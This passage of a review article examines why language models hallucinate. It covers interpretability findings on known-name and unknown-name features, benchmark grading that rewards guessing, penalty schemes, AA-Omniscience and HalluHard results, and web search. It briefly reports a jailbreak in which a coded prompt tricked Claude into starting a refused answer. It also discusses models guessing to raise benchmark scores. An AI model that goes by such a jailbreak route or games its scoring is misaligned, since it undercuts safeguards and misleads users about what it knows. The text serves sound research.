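They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. To find features for known names, they scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. They calculated these scores separately for the four kinds of name and selected the features with the highest minimum score across the four, so a feature that worked only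 for films would score low.

In the smaller model, one feature was active on the real names *12 Angry Men*, "Yellow Submarine" and Michael Jordan, and another on the altered names "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". The features that worked best across all four kinds were in the middle layers. A set of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended also tended to activate the feature for unknown names.

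To find out whether these features affect what a model does, the researchers added them to the hidden state of Gemma's chat version, a technique called steering:

x_new = x + α · d

where α sets the strength of the push. They asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined some of them without steering, and nearly all of them when they added the unknown-name feature. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they added the known-name feature. With the unknown-name feature, it declined to answer a question about a famous player.

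These pushes were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so they could have effects that the feature wouldn't normally have. A second test is more convincing because it adds nothing to the hidden state. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, yet the features changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning uses a mechanism that already exists after pretraining. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns when to abstain only from refusals attached to questions it can't answer. Refusals scattered at random would have no consistent link to the features.

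The features also seem to affect recall. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, normally carry facts from the end of a name to the position where the answer begins. Some of these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name also reduced this attention, which should make stored facts harder to retrieve.

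The signal was less visible when the researchers asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. Steering also affected refusals less in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't clear how well the result extends to much larger models.

### A default refusal in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial assistant that is several generations old by late 2026. The researchers identified features in the model and traced how these features raise or lower one another's activity on a particular prompt. They call connected groups of features circuits.

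One of their examples was Michael Batkin, a name Claude didn't recognise. When they gave it the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, without the usual chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". In a conversation, it said it couldn't find a record of him. The first response is what one would expect from pretraining.

Anthropic attributes Claude's refusal to answer about Batkin to a circuit that is active by default and leads Claude to say it has too little information. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which suppress this circuit, so Claude answers "basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so Claude declines to answer.

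When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed those for "unknown name" or "can't answer", Claude stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Changes in the other direction worked less well. Suppressing the "known answer" features for Jordan sometimes produced a word that suggested uncertainty, but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

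The same circuit can misfire without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some features for known entities and answers. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer.

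The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, when what matters is whether the model knows the particular fact. These can differ in two ways:

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Correct answer: Jordan's sport | Invented answer: a paper by Karpathy |
| **Unfamiliar name** | Unnecessary refusal | Justified refusal: Batkin's sport |

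The researchers gave no example of an unnecessary refusal, but one would be expected if a model had stored one fact about someone whose name it hardly recognised. Invented answers about familiar names fit the finding that models got the names of well-documented entities right much more often than their founding years.

This account covers a few short prompts in detail and doesn't show how many of Claude's hallucinations come from this kind of misfire. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, that some of what it shows may come from the tools, and that each prompt takes a few hours of human work to understand.

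### One wrong word and the rest of the answer

Once a model has begun to answer, its own words make it harder to stop. After "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", almost every likely continuation is a title. Once the software has chosen "Ghent" as Varnhout's birthplace, that word is part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. If the next sentence says where she learned bookbinding, a workshop in Ghent is now more likely than one in Utrecht, even if the model gave Ghent only a 12% probability as her birthplace. Muru Zhang and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in the title of a 2024 paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*.

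Kadavath and colleagues note that language models usually have no explicit way to tell their own text from text someone else supplied. A model could therefore treat a birthplace it has just invented much like one the user provided. In one experiment, they added hints to mathematics problems and measured P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model, though P(IK) was lower than with good hints. A model's own false sentence might mislead it in the same way, but Kadavath and colleagues did not test this.

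A different Anthropic experiment also showed pressure to finish a sentence once it has begun. The researchers used a coded prompt to trick Claude into starting an answer that it would normally refuse to give. Features that promote correct grammar and consistency then kept the answer going, and Claude refused only after it had completed the sentence. The experiment concerned safety rather than factual accuracy, but a sentence that needs a place name or a title probably creates similar pressure.

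### Specific answers about invented people

A person who doesn't know exactly where a cyclist was born might still be able to say he was born in Australia. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, studied whether language models do the same. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires but assert only what they know. Someone who is unsure can therefore retreat to a less specific statement.

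The researchers used about 4,500 facts of eight types, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters. They also had a language model replace the real names with similar-sounding invented ones. They tested Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because its training text is public and they could search it for the names. In samples of each type of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the type, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

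A simple classifier distinguished real names from invented ones using the model's hidden state at the end of the name. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it worked best on layers just before the middle. A second classifier used the hidden state just before the model completed the sentence to predict whether the completion would be specific, such as "Victoria", or general, such as "a region in Australia". It performed no better than chance on the early layers but performed well on the later ones.

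The models had both kinds of information, but they didn't use the first to decide the second. They overwhelmingly gave specific completions for real and invented names alike. Another language model graded the completions. It agreed with human annotators 94% of the time on whether a completion was compatible with the right answer, and 87% on whether it was specific.

This might have been a case of early commitment, in which a model begins a specific answer and then has to finish it. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues wrote correct general completions and wrong specific ones, then measured the models' surprisal, which is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. Smaller models had lower surprisal for the correct general completions, but the reverse was true for larger models, so early commitment can't be the whole explanation. The preference for specific completions was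 stronger when the prompt contained more context about the subject.

The result is less surprising for base models than it would be for assistants. A model trained only to imitate text names a place because writers usually do, as Kalai and colleagues' theory would predict. Pythia had no post-training that could have taught it to answer more vaguely about unfamiliar names, whereas in Gemma and Claude such names do appear to lead to refusals.

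Wording may also have affected the surprisal test. One of the general completions for a birthplace was "his hometown", and a model might give "he was born in his hometown" a low probability because the phrase is odd, not because the model favours specific completions. The classifier for names also had a fairly easy task. It mostly had to separate names that appear often in the training text from names that hardly appear at all. It didn't have to recognise a real person whose birthplace the text never gives, which is the case where Claude's circuit seems to fail.

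### Missing facts and failed recall

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use one it has, as when Gemma 2 9B favoured BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58. A model that doesn't know Varnhout's birthplace needs to abstain or look it up. Abstaining would also avoid the Volvo error, but better recall might have produced the right answer.

Whether a name is familiar doesn't help much with this second kind of error, because the model may know the subject well. The two kinds are also hard to separate in an experiment. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could be wrong, since a model may guess facts about a name it doesn't know, or fail to recall the facts they chose about a name it does know.

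They therefore also looked for a more direct sign that an answer would be wrong. They used an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters and included only questions that it answered. The best feature, which is active before the answer begins, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent something like "unknown".

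At that AUROC, the feature would rank a right answer and a wrong one in the wrong order about 27% of the time. So the model gives some wrong answers with less internal sign of doubt than some right ones. The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested was also overconfident near 0% and 100% when it judged whether proposed answers were true, though it was otherwise well calibrated. Having a model abstain below a confidence threshold would not catch errors like these.

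An and colleagues found a large overlap between the hidden states for questions that a model got right and those for questions it got wrong. Their classifier draws a flat boundary between the two groups, and the distance of a hidden state x from this boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are values the classifier has learned. The groups separate cleanly far from the boundary but are mixed together close to it. The researchers call this overlap the "gray zone", and it is the reason they kept only the most distant questions for training.

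They also compared reading the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, with reading it at the end of the answer. For Llama 3 8B, the choice made little difference. Training on the questions selected in each way gave combined scores of 77.1 and 76.7 on TriviaQA, and scores within 1 point on the other three test sets. This suggests that much of the useful information is already in the hidden state before the model starts to answer.

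### Recall and truth

Researchers disagree about what these classifiers detect. Some describe a "truthfulness" direction in the hidden state, and An and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) suggesting that a single boundary separates true from false across many tasks. Azizian and colleagues took the opposite view in the title of a 2025 workshop paper, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether what it says is true.

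On most quiz questions, these amount to the same thing, because a model that strongly recalls an answer is usually right. They differ when the model has a strong but false association, such as the superstition about broken mirrors. Karpathy's supposed paper may be a weaker example, since both his name and the title are strongly linked to deep learning. If the classifiers detect recall, they will classify errors of this kind as knowledge.

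The experiments above fit this view better than the idea that models have a general sense of truth. Ferrando's main features and the first classifier by Srinivas and colleagues respond to names, and a name is neither true nor false. Models produce P(IK) before giving any answer that could be true or false. Asking a model to judge a finished answer comes closer to a test of truth, but Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'". A better test would use many well-known falsehoods, for which explanations based on recall and on truth predict different results.

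There is little evidence about current systems. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models in these experiments were either Anthropic's base models from 2022 or open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Larger models generally predicted their own success better, but steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model, so the results for other models can't be predicted from size alone.

A signal of recall may be all a model needs to abstain from answering a question like where Varnhout was born, but it would not stop the model from repeating the superstition about mirrors.

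## Grading that rewards guessing, and what newer tests measure (2025–2026)

Language models carry some signal of whether they know an answer, and developers can train them to act on it, yet many commercial models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student taking an exam marked this way, can gain points by guessing and can't lose any.

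### Why abstaining never wins

If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions, an answer's expected score is the probability that it is correct, and abstaining always scores 0. There are finitely many plausible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has some chance of being correct, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

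Always answering "10 September" when asked for a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than zero. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how little it knows. It assumes that the grader will accept some answer other than an abstention, so it doesn't cover tests where declining is the correct response, such as tests that ask about invented bookshops.

The proof identifies the highest-scoring strategy, but a model won't follow it unless something pushes it to. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms that raise scores, and so end up with models that guess. The *TruthRL* experiments support part of this argument, since abstention fell to nearly zero when the reward treated abstentions as errors. Kalai and colleagues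 do not measure how much of the guessing in any commercial model comes from competition over benchmarks.

### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards to see how common this kind of grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each use a single test. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. The four leaderboards use ten tests in total.

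| How the test scores a response | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option from a list | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Correct option, or an answer that matches the key | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Mathematical answer equivalent to the key | Omni-MATH, the hardest level of MATH | None |
| Automatic check of a program or of instructions followed | SWE-bench, IFEval | None |
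| Rating out of 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

WildBench, which uses real conversations between users and chatbots, is the only exception, and a weak one. Under its grading instructions, a response gets 3 or 4 if it doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 if it is fair but has some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

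Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. If a model stated 0% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero if all the answers were wrong and as high as possible if they were all right.

A weakness of the survey is that most of the ten tests are not mainly about recalling facts. They involve tasks such as solving mathematics problems, repairing programs or writing a summary without commas, where an unsuccessful attempt may do little harm. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of a newer test, says that a model should never make up factual information, but that attempts that might not work are useful when someone is coding a new feature. The survey shows that the main benchmarks reward guessing, but not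 that a habit of always attempting mathematics problems carries over to factual questions such as strangers' birthdays. It may well carry over, since the opposite habit of refusing transferred from one set of questions to another in the experiments by An and colleagues.

### A model that guesses and a model that abstains

Accuracy can hide a large difference between models, as two from OpenAI show. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, to compare the older o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5. The table's last column adds what each model would score per 100 questions if it lost one point for each wrong answer.

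| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy, o4-mini ranks slightly above the GPT-5 model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Per 100 questions, the GPT-5 model gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so a penalty of more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would put it ahead.

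Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the *Nature* article and got somewhat different figures. o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. They then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

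These figures also roughly show how well GPT-5-mini had chosen when to abstain. It was right on about 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9% on the additional answers. This measurement is inexact because the model's answers could have changed between the two runs, but it had clearly been declining mostly the questions it couldn't answer.

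### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. By the same rule as for rewards in training, answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test's designer sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L, which gives

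L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 0.75/0.25 = 3 for a threshold of 0.75, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a threshold of 0.9. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version uses 3.

The table shows the expected score from answering at several levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0, so the model should answer only where the expected score is positive.

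| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | +0.12 | −0.76 | −2.52 | −7.80 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, the model again does best by answering only when it is more than t likely to be right. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores in the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense to answer only when one is more than 75% sure.

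Exams penalized wrong answers long before language models existed. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams use or have used such penalties, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Candidates often know about the penalty before they decide whether to guess.

### Telling the model how errors count

Earlier hallucination tests mostly applied penalties without telling the model. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which state the scoring in the prompt. Their suggested wording begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", then gives the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

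They have two reasons for this. One is that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every situation. Making up what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model that often abstains will score best under one system and a model that often guesses will score best under another, so each developer can argue for the system that favours its own model. Stating the penalty means one model could score best at every level, by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

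The other reason is that separate tests of hallucination have had little influence. The 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, found that such tests "have struggled to gain traction". Kalai and colleagues therefore want to add stated penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, including SWE-bench.

The *Nature* article tested whether an open rubric would give developers a better reason to reduce hallucination. The test used SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method for reducing hallucination was deliberately simple. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

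The first four columns of figures below are for questions asked without stating how answers would be scored. The last two show the score per 100 questions when the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1. The article reports scores rather than error rates, so the numbers of wrong answers were calculated by subtracting one score from another.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Score with stated penalty | The same, with check |
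|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 14 | 17 |

The consistency check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the grading included a stated penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score.

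Stating the scoring in the prompt also changed the models' behaviour without any check. With a 1-point penalty for each error, Grok 4 would have scored 2 if the penalty wasn't in the prompt, but it scored 22 when it was. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to guess, so it had been withholding some correct answers.

The article also reports that the method helped when errors carried no penalty, but this result is less convincing because the researchers changed the method. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so they replaced the consistency check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points. This shows that a system can switch procedures depending on whether errors matter, but not that a hallucination check improves accuracy. Both procedures also take more computation than a single answer, because they require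 two answers and a comparison for every question.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a separate benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

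The test has two measures that are easy to confuse. The index, which the company now calls the net score, is

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / (all questions)

It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, so answering pays when the model is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = (wrong answers) / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

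The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. An 86% hallucination rate therefore means that when the model didn't produce the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining, not that 86% of its answers were wrong. Suppose a model answers 57 of 100 questions correctly. If its hallucination rate is 86%, it answered 0.86 × 43, or about 37, of the other 43 questions wrongly, and its index would be 20. If the rate is 4%, it answered 0.04 × 43, or fewer than two, wrongly, and its index would be 55 with the same accuracy.

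When the AA-Omniscience test appeared in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. According to Artificial Analysis, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but the most accurate models tended to guess. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the original version of the test, with an index of 44. The leading models improved a great deal within a year, even without web search.

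Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it and its results aren't comparable with earlier results. As of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

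Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply 22 wrong answers in 100, and so a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Argon had an even lower hallucination rate but was not in the top three on net score, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of questions correctly.

### The lowest rate can belong to a model that knows almost nothing

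On the original version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with only a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September 2026, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that the model declined the vast majority of questions. Its index was −1, while other models of about its size scored between −70 and −89 because they attempted many more questions and got most of them wrong.

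A hallucination rate of 1% and an index of −1 mean that the model answered almost no questions correctly. If it answered none correctly, the hallucination rate would be calculated over all its responses, and one wrong answer in every 100 would give exactly these two scores. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score better on both measures, with a rate of 0% and an index of 0.

Its larger relative, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and had an index of −12, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). That implies about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. The table compares it with the other models, using approximate numbers per 100 questions. The two small models took the original version of the test, and the two large ones took version 1.1.

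| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | Nearly all |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8 | 20 | 72 | 22% | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |

MiniCPM5-2B has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable, but most of the answers it gives are wrong. Fable's answers are right about three quarters of the time, though it rarely declines to answer when it doesn't know. A commenter in MiniCPM5-2B's forum on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, similarly warns that a low rate can come from frequent refusals, and recommends also looking at accuracy and the share of questions answered.

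There is little sign that developers have distorted the results by training on the 10% of questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1, with an average difference of 0.2 points. In September 2026, the test was also one of ten in the company's Intelligence Index, a main leaderboard, which weakens the claim that separate tests of hallucination get ignored.

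### Longer conversations that require citations

People often ask for an explanation of a legal rule or a research method, and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in such conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each response, another language model writes the user's next question, until the conversation has three turns.

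In the first three subjects, the model has to cite sources for its factual claims. A judging system then does the following:

1. It extracts individual claims, each with its citation, from the response.
2. It searches the web for evidence and fetches the full text where necessary, including PDFs.
3. It checks whether the source exists and the citation is accurate.
4. It checks whether the source supports the claim.

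A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have accepted this claim.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of these three subjects and checked up to five claims per response. They used all 200 programming questions, but counted a whole response as a hallucination if it contained a single invented package, function or installation command. The averages therefore combine the share of hallucinated claims in the three subjects with the share of hallucinated responses in programming.

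| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming. All these models had successors by late 2026, so the figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for judging current products.

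The rates without search are also less alarming than they look, because they measure how often claims are unfaithful to the cited source, not how often they are false. A model without search has to recall both a fact and its source. If it makes a true statement about a medicine but cites the wrong guideline, the claim counts as a hallucination.

The judging system makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from the research questions. The system's verdict matched their shared verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the citation was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on the first judgment and 92.5% on the second.

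In subjects that required citations, the models hallucinated more in later turns. They could see their earlier responses, and they repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn. This resembles the way one wrong word can lead to more errors within a single answer. In programming, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on, probably because users start with a broad request and then ask about a particular function or error.

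Reasoning helped some models, but more reasoning didn't always help more. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude's rate hardly changed between low and high reasoning settings, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than its ordinary one. Models that reason more tend to write longer responses with more claims and references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

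### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a separate test, with 350 short questions, of when models abstain. In art and research, they used the same question templates for made-up subjects and for real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations.

Models abstained more often on the invented subjects and hallucinated more often about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in a model's training data, while a real but obscure one may have left some. The model then recognises the title without having learned the answer, and a guess has some chance of being right.

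This fits what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could suppress the default refusal even when the model lacked the fact. By the same reasoning, a model might be less likely to invent facts about Ilse Varnhout, who doesn't exist, than about a real bookbinder mentioned in two exhibition catalogues in its training data. Tests that rely on invented subjects may therefore underestimate how often models make things up about real people. However, the comparison has only 100 questions of each kind (50 in art and 50 in research), and some invented titles may sound false.

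The models also abstained far more often on these short questions than in long responses. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure subjects, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning. *AbstentionBench* had reported that reasoning makes models abstain less, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

### How web search changes the problem

Search can almost eliminate the knowledge gap for short questions with well-documented answers. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so this is close to the highest score anyone could expect.

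Search works by putting the fact in the model's prompt, so the model doesn't need to have it in its weights. Suppose someone asks where a real but obscure bookbinder was born. Without search, the model knows the town only if it learned it in training. With search, it has to write a suitable query, choose a page, find the relevant sentence and report it accurately. Researchers studied that last step, staying faithful to a document, in summarisers before language models began to answer from memory.

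Each step can fail. The model may search for the wrong thing because it lacks background knowledge. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model asked about MCP, a term in AI software, should search for "Model Context Protocol", not "Multi Client Persistence". The model may also find a page about someone else with the same name. Or it may find the right page, which says the bookbinder trained in Ghent, but report that she was born there.

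Errors of this last kind remain common, even with search. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

Fan and colleagues think one cause is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may then cite a paper after seeing only its title or a short extract. Claude also cited encyclopaedias more often and research papers less often than GPT-5.2, which probably explains part of the difference in their scores. If so, Claude's better score doesn't necessarily mean it reads a given document more accurately.

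Access to the text is only part of the explanation, though. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents and puts them in the model's prompt. They report that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the documents, even when the documents are relevant.

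A faithful answer can also be false if the page is wrong. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still has to guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that their proof still applies in that case, because a test that grades answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing whether or not the model can search.

### Do users want to hear "I don't know"?

One objection is that people use an assistant to get answers, and may prefer one that guesses when unsure. WildBench's scale seems to reflect this view, although it is based on what the test's designers consider helpful, not on how users choose between products. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold with their questions. In that respect, a test with unstated penalties is closer to ordinary use.

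They reply that an open rubric does not force a model to be cautious. Someone who wants ideas for a crossword clue can ask for a best guess, while someone checking a dose can ask the model to answer only if it is nearly certain. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore better for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better for anyone who minds errors more than that.

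A model can also do more than answer or refuse. It could say that a birthday is sometime in autumn, ask which person the user means, or give a guess and label it as one. Tests with only three outcomes can't properly reward such responses, a limitation Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Stating exact probabilities doesn't always solve this, since few people would want to hear that a model is 1/365 certain of a date.

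### Can a penalty teach a model what it knows?

A more serious objection is that a scoring system can make abstention worthwhile but can't help a model recognize which of its answers are wrong. The *Nature* experiment supports this. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt explained the scoring. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

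A negative score here means that the share of the model's answers that were correct was below the stated threshold. So when the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, fewer than 90% of each model's answers were correct. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

Kalai and colleagues argue that recognising one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how confident it should be. Their experiment partly supports this. The consistency check removed many wrong answers without new facts or further training, so the models already contained unused information about their own reliability. GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

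Comparing two answers won't catch every error, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it both times. Penalties for wrong answers would at least give developers a reason to look for better signals of error.

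## How object hallucination differs from factual hallucination (2023–2026)

A language model can misreport a web page even when a search has put the right page in its prompt. Object hallucination is similar because the answer is also in the input. If a vision-language model reports a fork in a photograph of a bare table, the cause isn't a gap in its parametric knowledge. Either the visual information didn't reach the language model, or it did but something else, such as the model's expectations, had more influence on the answer. Researchers disagree about which of these usually happens. A better image encoder would address the first problem but wouldn't help much with the second.

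### Usual companions, doubtful words and late words

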